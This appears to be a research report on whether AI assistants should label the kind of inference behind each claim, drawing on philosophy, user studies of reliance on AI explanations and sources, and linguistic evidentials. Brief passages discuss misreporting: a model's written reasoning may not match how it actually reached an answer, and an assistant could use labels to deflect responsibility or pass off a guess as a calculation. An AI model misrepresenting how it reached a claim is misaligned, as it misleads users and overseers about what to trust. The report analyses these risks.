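# Labelling the kind of inference behind an AI assistant's claims

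## Four kinds of support, and what a label could mean

An AI assistant's answer usually contains many claims. Some follow from other claims by logic or arithmetic, some apply a statistic to the user's case, some rest on a comparison with a similar case, and some repeat what a document or a manufacturer has stated. In ordinary prose, all four kinds look alike. A *support label* is a mark on a claim that shows what kind of inference or source supports it. Whether assistants should attach such labels is largely an empirical question, but no study appears to have tested labels for all four kinds on users, so any argument for or against them has to draw on related research. Anyone who wants to build or judge the labels first has to decide what they would mean.

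### The kinds of inference and how each one fails

*Deduction* is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. If all As are Bs and a is an A, then a is a B, and no further fact can overturn that conclusion while the premises are true. A deduction can go wrong only if a premise is false or a step is invalid, such as an arithmetic mistake. A competent reader can find an invalid step from the text alone.

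*Statistical generalization* draws conclusions about other cases from observed cases or rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives this example: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. Every premise can be true even if Louise is among the other 4 per cent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, or the group may be the wrong one for the person. If Louise grew up abroad, the 96 per cent rate probably doesn't apply to her.

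*Analogy* is inference from one case to another because the two are alike in some respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, therefore T has Q or something like it. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, which is similar in structure to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into the same S shape that morphine did. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller. An analogy fails when the likeness is irrelevant to the conclusion, or when a relevant difference goes unnoticed. Counting likenesses does not prevent these failures. "Has the same colour as" has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", yet it would be absurd to infer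 that congruent line segments come in clusters because swans of the same colour come in flocks. According to the same entry, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference. Builders of labels therefore have little reason to expect software to pass or fail analogies as a proof checker passes or fails deductions.

*Testimony* here means accepting a claim because a person, document or system says so. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionists, who require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and non-reductionists, who think the hearer may believe the speaker by default. Both agree that the hearer loses this entitlement when they have an unanswered reason to think the testimony false. Goldman (2001) gives an example in *Experts*,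 a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities. A driver rests in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Testimony fails when the speaker was in no position to know or had an interest in misleading.

These four leave out a common fifth, *inference to the best explanation*, which philosophers also call abduction. For example, Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, but someone later sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If the observer then learns that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, the inference may no longer hold, even though every earlier premise is still true. This kind of inference can also fail from the start because the reasoner never considered the true explanation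 and so chose what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot".

The kinds are not sharply distinct. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and concludes that all elephants are grey may be extending a frequency or explaining why no other colour has turned up. Some philosophers hold that trusting testimony is also an inference to an explanation, because the best explanation of why an informant asserts something is normally that the informant believes it for good reasons. Existing labelling schemes divide the kinds differently, and none can place every case clearly in one kind.

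### A heat pump, with invented figures

Suppose a household asks an assistant whether to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump, a machine that uses electricity to move heat from outside into the house. All the figures that follow are inventions for the sake of the example. The household burns 12,000 kWh of gas a year at 6p per kWh and so pays £720. The boiler is 90 per cent efficient, which means the house receives 10,800 kWh of heat. Electricity costs 25p per kWh. A pump that delivers 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity would need 3,600 kWh, at a cost of £900 a year. At 4 units it would need 2,700 kWh, or £675. If *r* stands for the units of heat per unit of electricity, the yearly cost is

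(10,800 ÷ *r*) × £0.25 = £2,700 ÷ *r*,

and this equals the £720 gas bill when *r* is 3.75.

All of that is deduction, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it. But the verdict depends on whether this pump will deliver more than 3.75 units in this house, which can't be calculated from the bills. The answer therefore includes a statistical generalization: of 500 monitored pumps in houses of similar age, 400 delivered more than 3.75 units over the year, so this one probably will too. It also includes an analogy (a neighbour's house of the same age and size became cheaper to heat after a pump was installed) and testimony (the maker says the pump lasts 20 years).

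The philosopher Mary Hesse required that, in a good analogy, the features that cause the outcome in the known case are not among the known differences between the two cases. A heat pump delivers more heat per unit of electricity when it can send cooler water round the house, and underfloor heating works with cooler water than small old radiators need. If the neighbour has underfloor heating and the household has small old radiators, the match in age and floor area gives the analogy little support. The comparison also contains an unstated inference to the best explanation, because somebody has concluded that the pump lowered the neighbour's bills, when a mild winter could have done the same.

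The maker's 20-year figure matters more than its place at the end of the answer suggests. At 4 units the pump saves £45 a year, or £900 over 20 years before repair costs. If buying and installing it costs £1,500 more than a new boiler, those savings won't cover the difference.

Labelling "the pump will be cheaper to run" as "deduced" describes the last step correctly but misleads readers about the claim, because they will take the certainty of the arithmetic to cover the forecast it relies on. The probability that all the premises of an argument are true can be no higher than that of the least probable premise, and it is often lower. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the pump will beat 3.75 and 80 per cent sure that it will last 20 years should, if the two are independent, be only 64 per cent sure of both. The conclusion may have other support, but it would have to come from outside this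 argument. An accurate label would name both the step and the most uncertain premise, such as "calculated, from a survey of installed pumps".

### Three things a label could describe

Even the word "deduction" beside the figure 3.75 is ambiguous. It could describe the *stated support*, the argument the answer gives for the claim. It could describe the *causal route*, the process inside the model that produced the claim. A reader could also take it to describe the *information source*, which might be training, a retrieved document, a tool or the user.

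The stated support and the causal route can easily differ. A model might reproduce "about 3.75" from a web page in its training data and write out the division afterwards. The division would still be valid, so "deduction" would correctly label the stated support but not the causal route. The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer, is more text from the same model, even though it looks like a view of the causal route. Only experiments can show whether it is a *faithful explanation*, one that correctly describes the causal route and does not merely sound reasonable.

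Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions, reference and causation, that a model's report about itself must meet before it counts as evidence. Roughly, the report has to be about the state in question, and that state has to have helped cause the report. Šekrst studies what models write about their own consciousness, so the findings don't transfer to claims about heating bills, but the two conditions still apply. When an assistant writes "I worked this out", that is evidence of working out only if working out led to the sentence.

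The source of a claim is easier to establish when a model opens a document or runs a calculator, because the surrounding software can keep a record. Material from training usually has no such record. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper on what language models inherit from human text, predicts that the general patterns of a practice survive training more consistently than the identity of sources does. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but if it holds, "from training" will often be the most specific label anyone can honestly give.

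Nor can a builder read the kind of support off the source. In the heat-pump answer the survey and the brochure are both retrieved documents, and they support their claims in different ways:

| Claim | Stated support | Information source | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even is 3.75 | Deduction | Bills from the user, sum from a calculator | A wrong price or a slip in the sum |
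| This pump will probably beat 3.75 | Statistical generalization | Retrieved survey | Radiators unlike those in the surveyed houses |
| Heating will get cheaper, as it did next door | Analogy | The user | Underfloor heating next door |
| The pump will last 20 years | Testimony | Retrieved brochure | A lifetime figure with no long-term test behind it |

The table has no column for causal route because nobody can determine it from the answer alone. A household can judge whether an argument is good without knowing the causal route, but an engineer needs to know it to tell whether the model will reason soundly about the next house.

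### What the kind of support adds to a probability

Labelling the kind of support can help a reader choose how to check a claim, which a simpler design that printed only a confidence number would not do. Suppose the household is 80 per cent confident that the pump will beat 3.75 and equally confident that it will last 20 years. To check the first claim, it would ask how the survey chose its houses and whether its own radiators resemble theirs. Those questions would not help with the second claim, for which it would ask how the maker arrived at 20 years, what the maker gains from a long figure and how the maker's earlier figures turned out. Goldman lists interests, biases and track record among the evidence that a novice can use to judge an expert.

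New evidence would also affect the two claims differently, which their equal percentages don't show. Another 500 monitored pumps with the same result would make the survey's rate more reliable, but another 500 retailers quoting 20 years would add no support if all of them had copied the brochure. Goldman makes this point about rumours, which gain no credibility from additional tellers who simply heard the same story. If the maker turned out to have tested its pumps for only a few months, the lifetime claim would lose its support, but the forecast would not change.

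Some support can't be expressed as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy distinguishes arguments that raise the probability of a conclusion from arguments that only show it to be worth taking seriously. The neighbour's experience might be a good reason to pay for a heating engineer's visit even if it doesn't justify any particular percentage.

Readers still need the number as well as the label. A household that has to decide tonight and cannot check anything learns more from "80 per cent" than from "statistical". Nor do the kinds form a ranking, because a deduction from a mistyped gas price is weaker support than the word of an honest installer. The label is useful when the reader has time to look further or expects to learn more later.

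### The objection that it is all testimony

One possible objection is that the four kinds become one once the answer reaches the user, who sees only text and either believes it or doesn't. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, compares chatbot output with the traditional sources of knowledge and finds it "most like testimony", though without the competence and sincerity that people assume in a human speaker. (Magnus's account of what chatbots can do is dated, but the comparison does not depend on it.) *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people ordinarily use these systems as sources of testimony by default, encouraged by first-person language and built-in apologies, although some researchers and professionals treat every output as data to verify. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present systems may lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is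 Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, therefore proposes modelling them as if they were testifiers, which is enough for the objection.

Many people do read an answer that way, but an argument also lets a reader check the conclusion. Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. A hearer has direct justification for a conclusion when they become justified in believing the premises and in believing that the premises support it. With indirect justification, the hearer judges from the speaker's performance that the speaker probably knows, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. A household that reads the gas price off its own bill and redoes the division has direct justification for 3.75. The assistant suggested the argument, but the household no longer needs to trust the assistant on that point.

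Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, notes that mathematicians will accept an argument from expert testimony in unofficial settings, such as when choosing a conjecture to work on, but not in official practice. Easwaran requires a proof to be transferable. D’Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, explains that a proof is transferable if a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem solely from prior knowledge and the information in the proof.

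The heat-pump verdict as a whole does not transfer to the household in that way. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric when it lies outside the field and may be within the novice's reach. The gas price is exoteric, but the performance of the 500 monitored pumps is esoteric for nearly everyone, and a user who can't assess the survey takes its result on trust whatever the label. For that user, and for anyone who could check but doesn't, the objection stands, and the label is one more thing to take on trust. Labels could even do harm, because users might mistake a tidy row of them for a sign of expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth argument is a poor sign of expertise, and Magnus adds that chatbots break the usual link between an expert's style and an expert's knowledge.

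How much checking is worth depends on how well people do it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, offers a small model. An assistant's claims are true with probability *a*, and the user, who either believes or ignores each one, sorts true from false correctly with probability *b*. The probability that a believed claim is true is then

*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, this comes to about 0.93, so a good filter makes a mediocre source quite usable. Out of 100 claims, such a user believes 54 true ones and 4 false ones, and ignores 36 false ones and 6 true ones. Believing the 4 false claims is *overreliance* (accepting a wrong AI answer), and ignoring the 6 true ones is *underreliance* (rejecting a correct one).

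Iizuka does not claim that people filter this well, and suspects that the habit of treating programs as people makes it harder. In the model, both errors also have the same rate, but a label could easily make the rates differ. A household that accepts anything labelled "deduction" and discounts anything labelled "testimony" would accept a verdict calculated from a mistyped gas price and reject a lifetime figure that the maker had got right.

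## How explanations and sources change people's reliance on AI answers

Researchers have measured how the things assistants already add to their answers, chiefly explanations, links to sources and warnings, affect overreliance and underreliance. They typically show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and count how often people accept each kind. An addition improves people's judgement if they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but if they accept more of both, it has only made them more willing to agree.

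### Explanations and sources have different effects

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked each of 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented assistant whose text came from ChatGPT-4o and whose links came from the AI search engine Perplexity. They did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (the stated support for the answer), some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

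| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a label should also do. Without either, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Participants could hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one. They rated the justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

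Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the assistant was wrong, but it helped people when the assistant was right. The better design therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers only if the assistant was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, people would be correct in about 74 per cent of cases with both sources and an explanation, and in 69 per cent with sources alone. Accepting every answer would make them correct in 90 per cent of cases.

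That arithmetic leaves out anything the user can contribute, such as facts about their own house that the assistant lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied people who knew a relevant fact and also knew that the AI lacked it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a brief display of it, and 81.7 per cent when they saw an extensive one. The increase is small, but agreement should have fallen if seeing the reasoning prompted people to notice what was missing from it. The brief display raised agreement about as much as the extensive one, so even a support label, which is about the shortest reason an answer can carry, may not be brief enough to avoid this effect.

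People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT-4o while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the explanations came in steps and some because they came with sources. Three firmly rejected that idea. If ordinary users are like the nine, many will think "deduction" beside a claim describes how the assistant reached it, even if the builder meant the label to describe only the stated support.

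### Whether people check

Sources can reduce overreliance even when nobody opens them, because some people distrust an answer that has none. Reading them should help more, but in the main experiment 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and they were no more likely to do so when the answer was wrong. When a wrong answer came with sources, people who clicked ended up correct 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still answered incorrectly, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

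In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting two evidence documents for each claim one click away in the same window. Their 208 participants judged eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave a verdict and a percentage of certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

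This time, nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. They used the verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, but it did affect how much people read. In the control group, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with explanations.

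It would be easy to conclude that explanations are harmless once evidence is close at hand, but the experiment is weaker than that. Every group had the evidence, so nothing shows how people would have behaved without it. Participants who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5 per cent of the time, and the control group did so 35.5 per cent of the time. That difference of 4 points could easily be chance, but it is also about the size of the increase that Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers. The choice was different too. "Do more research" cost participants nothing, whereas a quiz forces people to commit to an answer. (The doctoral thesis of Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment word for word, so it does not add a second result.)

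The researchers removed the source names from the evidence and told participants to treat all of it as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this and tried to guess the sources from the format and language. Some took the mere presence of statistics as a sign of quality. One reported siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed that the sources were respectable. A "statistical" label might produce the same reaction in people who never ask how a survey sample was chosen.

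### Explanations that expose an error

An explanation can also reduce overreliance when the mistake is visible in it. Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers in the quiz contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the comparison rests on three particular questions, which people may have found easier to doubt for other reasons.

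Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tried marking such conflicts for the reader. Their chatbot analyses records of website visits and links each figure in its answer to the steps that produced it. For example, it might report that 31.3 per cent of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart but never reached the checkout. The reader can point at the figure and see that the system selected those visitors, found that 67.3 per cent put something in their cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. This is closer to a label for deduction than anything in the other experiments in this group, because it shows both the calculation and where its inputs came from.

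In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten statements about a shopping site from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw computer code that produced the figures, and a third also saw the linked steps. In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct, and average ratings were 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with linked steps. In the second, four statements were wrong. Some misreported a result, for example by giving a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000", and others came from an analysis that left out a step, such as restricting the data to one age group.

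| What people saw | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The last row looks excellent, but the interface helped people who saw the linked steps by colouring each wrong claim and the step that conflicted with it red. The code had no such marks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of showing the steps from the benefit of pointing out the error. It also tested only errors that the system had caught, and readers might be more easily misled by tidy steps around an error it had missed. The code is the fairer test of unaided checking, and it did help, even though most people in that group were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The red marks also had a drawback. People who saw the linked steps rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, against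 1.80 for people who saw code, although the statements contained the same errors. All of these results are ratings, and nobody had to act on them.

Unmarked explanations did well in one experiment on verbal logic. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks people to analyse short arguments. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly, so a student who always copied it would score 60 per cent. Each student saw its answer either alone or with one further aid:

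| Aid | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who saw the model's own explanations scored higher than they would have by copying its answers. They followed more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, which explanations had failed to achieve in the factual quiz. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each reason against the text, whereas most can't check Brazil's population from memory. This can't be the only reason, because the expert's explanations concerned the same texts and helped much less. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since each group had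 only 20 students. The paper gives an identical test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests a transcription error in one of them.

The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation as well. Seeing the answer barely changed their confidence, but seeing the explanation raised it. In another experiment, with 100 students, explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. Students who saw explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent, but the AI answers they saw came from a different model, DCNet, and the overall difference between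 the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that readers struggle to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. They also caution that the LSAT and puzzle experiments used different models, explanations and probabilities, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Warnings and extra effort

A designer can try to make people more careful instead of giving them reasons. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of doing this on 400 people recruited online. Everyone answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The plain version gave an answer and an explanation. A second version added a fixed disclaimer with a request to verify the information. A third coloured the words the model had assigned a low probability.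 The last withheld the final answer, so readers had to work it out from the explanation.

Half the advice on the LSAT questions was correct. The researchers looked only at cases where the advice conflicted with a person's first answer, because following it shows reliance only in those cases. They divided the rate at which people followed correct advice by the rate at which they followed incorrect advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, and a higher ratio means that they are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

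| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Coloured words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes led people to follow less of the bad advice, but coloured words and a withheld answer also led them to follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on the LSAT, not on the jars, where the researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. They compared this ratio twelve times, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only the disclaimer's result fell below the usual 5 per cent threshold, at 4 per cent, so it could well be luck. None of the versions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were. Bo and colleagues expect people to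 stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

The plain advice in this trial included an explanation, yet people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Cohen's students did better on the same type of question, but the groups differed in several ways. The students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, while the online participants could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses. The students also saw the AI's answer from the start, while the online participants saw it only after committing to their own. Good explanations may help mainly when readers have a reason to work through them.

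*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a research review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), supports the doubt about disclaimers. It covers an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took diagnostic advice. More specific information worked better when Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. Across three domains, this helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately. A support label would be more like those descriptions than like a general warning if readers knew how each kind of support fails.

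### Why explanations raise reliance

The researchers' main account is that people judge an answer by how well it reads when they lack the knowledge or time to judge its content. Fluency is easy to notice, so people take it as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people were convinced even by explanations that contained very little. An explanation may also make an answer seem complete. Kim and colleagues found that 71.4 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when a correct answer came on its own, compared with 28.2 per cent when it came with an explanation.

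Effort explains much of the rest. People check less when the effort seems greater than the likely benefit. Blanchard and colleagues use this to explain why sources and explanations have different effects. A source makes checking easier, while an explanation may leave checking just as hard but make it feel unnecessary. The contrast between links to other websites and documents in the same window fits this account. So does the jar task, in which people often kept their own estimate when using the advice required a calculation.

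Contradictions are easy to notice because readers need only the answer itself. For example, they can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. The explanations in the quiz were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. The researchers expect the effect to shrink or vanish in long, technical answers where conflicting statements are hard to spot.

These accounts are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all the experiments in their review measure reliance, but few measure whether people became suspicious or tried to check the answer. A person who rejects a wrong answer may have found the error, distrusted the tone or guessed.

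If the accounts are right, the word "deduction" alone beside the heat pump's break-even figure would probably work like a fluent explanation, reassuring the household without giving it anything to check. Printing the gas price and the division next to the figure would make a mistyped price easier to catch. For the forecast, a link to the survey's description of its houses would save the household more effort than a link to the survey's front page.

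### Quiz questions and advice

Most of these results come from questions with a known answer. None of the five main experiments asked people to make a decision about their own lives, and none labelled the kind of inference behind a claim. Other researchers have tested argument maps and some simpler labels.

| Experiment | What people did | Model | AI answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Factual quiz | ChatGPT-4o, with links from Perplexity | Half |
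| Warren and colleagues | Accepted a fact-check or asked for more research | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Half |
| Cohen and colleagues | LSAT questions and visual puzzles | ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DCNet for the puzzles | 60% in the LSAT and 100-student puzzle experiments |
| Law and colleagues | Rated statements about shopping data | A prototype chatbot, with code from Claude Code | All, then 60% |
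| Bo and colleagues | LSAT questions and jar estimates | GPT-4o | Half on the LSAT |

The studies closest to real advice tend to test whether an AI system helps at all, without comparing explanations and sources. Among those that Blanchard and colleagues review, Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose cars with either an AI search tool or ordinary search. People were more satisfied with the AI tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public a language model to help them identify medical conditions. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. People may not check sources even when the stakes are high. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on health questions in which people clicked sources only about 7 per cent of the time.

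A household deciding about a heat pump has more reason to check than someone answering a quiz for a few dollars, and may have weeks to do it. But it will also meet far fewer errors than these participants did. The experiments made 40 to 50 per cent of answers wrong to measure reactions to mistakes, and people whose assistant is nearly always right may stop looking for errors. All the named models are also well behind current ones. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often within a few sentences, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

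## Choosing the set of labels

People already have several ways of marking how they know what they say, and the builder of an AI assistant can borrow from them. Some languages mark it in the verb, Indian philosophers argued for centuries over which ways of knowing to list, and American intelligence analysts work under a written rule. Only the intelligence rule has been tested for how consistently people apply it. These schemes show which designs people can use, but not whether labels would improve anyone's decisions.

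### Evidentials in grammar

An *evidential* is a grammatical marker, often a verb ending, that shows what kind of evidence the speaker has. English speakers can add "reportedly" or "it seems" if they wish, but speakers of some other languages have to choose a marker whenever they make a statement. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials of some type. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four endings, shown here with the verb for "burned":

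| Ending | Meaning | The speaker's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *-ink'e* | burned | Felt it |
| *-ine* | must have burned | Saw circumstantial evidence |
| *-le* | burned, they say | Heard it from someone |
| *-a* | burned | Knows directly, probably from seeing it |

Turkish makes a simpler division. *Geldi* means "came", while *gelmiş* means "came, as far as I understand". The ending *-miş* covers both hearsay and inference, so a listener learns that the evidence is indirect but not which type it is. The most common system has one marker for reports and leaves everything else unmarked. Tuyuca, a language of the Amazon, makes more distinctions, separating sight, the other senses, inference, report and assumption.

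People can therefore label every statement they make, at least when the set of labels is small and they have used it since childhood. Users of an assistant would have to learn its labels from a short explanation, which they might not read. The grammatical categories also differ from the four kinds of support, because languages that divide inference tend to do so by its starting point, such as physical traces or general knowledge, rather than by its logical form. Lojban does have separate markers for deduction and induction, but it is an invented language.

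An evidential is meant to show the type of evidence, not the speaker's confidence, but speakers of some languages also use an indirect marker to suggest doubt or avoid responsibility. The linguist Lev Michael describes a mother in a Nanti community in the Peruvian Amazon whose young daughter had burned herself. Asked how it had happened, the mother answered with a marker that means roughly "presumably", which helped to deflect the blame. An assistant could use "according to the manufacturer" in the same way. Labels can also make listeners judge a false statement more harshly. They will probably think the speaker was mistaken if it was marked as a belief, but lying if it was marked as something personally seen. Likewise, it is worse for an assistant to label a guess as a calculation than simply to guess.

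### The Nyāya sources of knowledge

Nyāya is a school of Indian philosophy whose founding text dates from about 200 CE. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* describes the four sources of knowledge that the school recognises. Perception comes from contact between a sense and its object. Inference goes from a sign to something unobserved, as when someone sees smoke on a hill and concludes that there is a fire. Comparison makes a thing known through its likeness to something familiar. Testimony is an assertion by someone who knows the matter and is willing to report it without distortion.

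These names resemble support labels more than the categories do. The standard example of comparison is a man who has heard that a water buffalo looks something like a cow, and who later meets one and recognises it. Nyāya philosophers restrict comparison to this sort of vocabulary learning, and would treat most of what this report calls analogy as inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) explains that a kitchen hearth, where smoke and fire also go together, supports the conclusion that there is fire on a smoky hill because the two are alike in a relevant way. Deduction and statistical generalization also count as inference. A builder who copied the Nyāya list would therefore have one label for three of the four kinds of support, and a perception label that would suit only claims read from a photograph or a sensor.

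The Nyāya terms also apply only to successes. If someone mistakes dust for smoke and concludes that there is a fire, Nyāya philosophers call this a false imitation of inference. Support labels have to cover bad arguments too, because readers need them there as much as on good ones. A Nyāya source is the process that produced a belief, so it corresponds to the causal route and not to the stated support. The early commentator Vātsyāyana thought that people could notice this process in themselves and think "My knowledge is inferential". Experiments would have to test whether a model can do anything similar.

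Nyāya philosophers trust a belief by default and examine its source only when a doubt arises, which is a reason to let readers call up labels when they want them. Vātsyāyana also argued that testimony is a separate source from inference because people confirm the two differently. A good test for any proposed pair of labels is whether people would confirm the two kinds of claim differently.

Other schools recognised different sources of knowledge. According to Dasgupta (1922), in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 1*, the Cārvāka school accepted only perception, the Buddhists and the Vaiśeṣika school added inference, and the Sāṃkhya school added testimony as a third source. The Buddhists and Vaiśeṣikas treated testimony as a kind of inference, in which the hearer concludes that a claim is true because a trustworthy speaker made it. Picascia notes that this dispute is about how speaker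 and hearer divide the epistemic work as well as about classification. An assistant's choice of labels also affects that division, since readers will expect an argument if a brochure's claim is marked as inference, but can see that they have to judge the speaker if it is marked as testimony.

### Information, assumptions and judgments

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards for intelligence analysis. Under the third, reports "should clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information" from assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the directive because Congress had called for standards of analysis in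 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

Analysts must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and they should explain what would follow if it were wrong. The four kinds of support don't include assumptions, although advice often contains them. For example, someone who multiplies this year's saving on a heat pump by 20 assumes that relative energy prices will stay the same for 20 years.

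The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is. Readers easily confuse the two, and ODNI forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. A builder who shows a probability along with a support label risks the same confusion, because "80 per cent, from a survey" could mean that the forecast has an 80 per cent chance of being right or that 80 per cent of the surveyed cases went that way.

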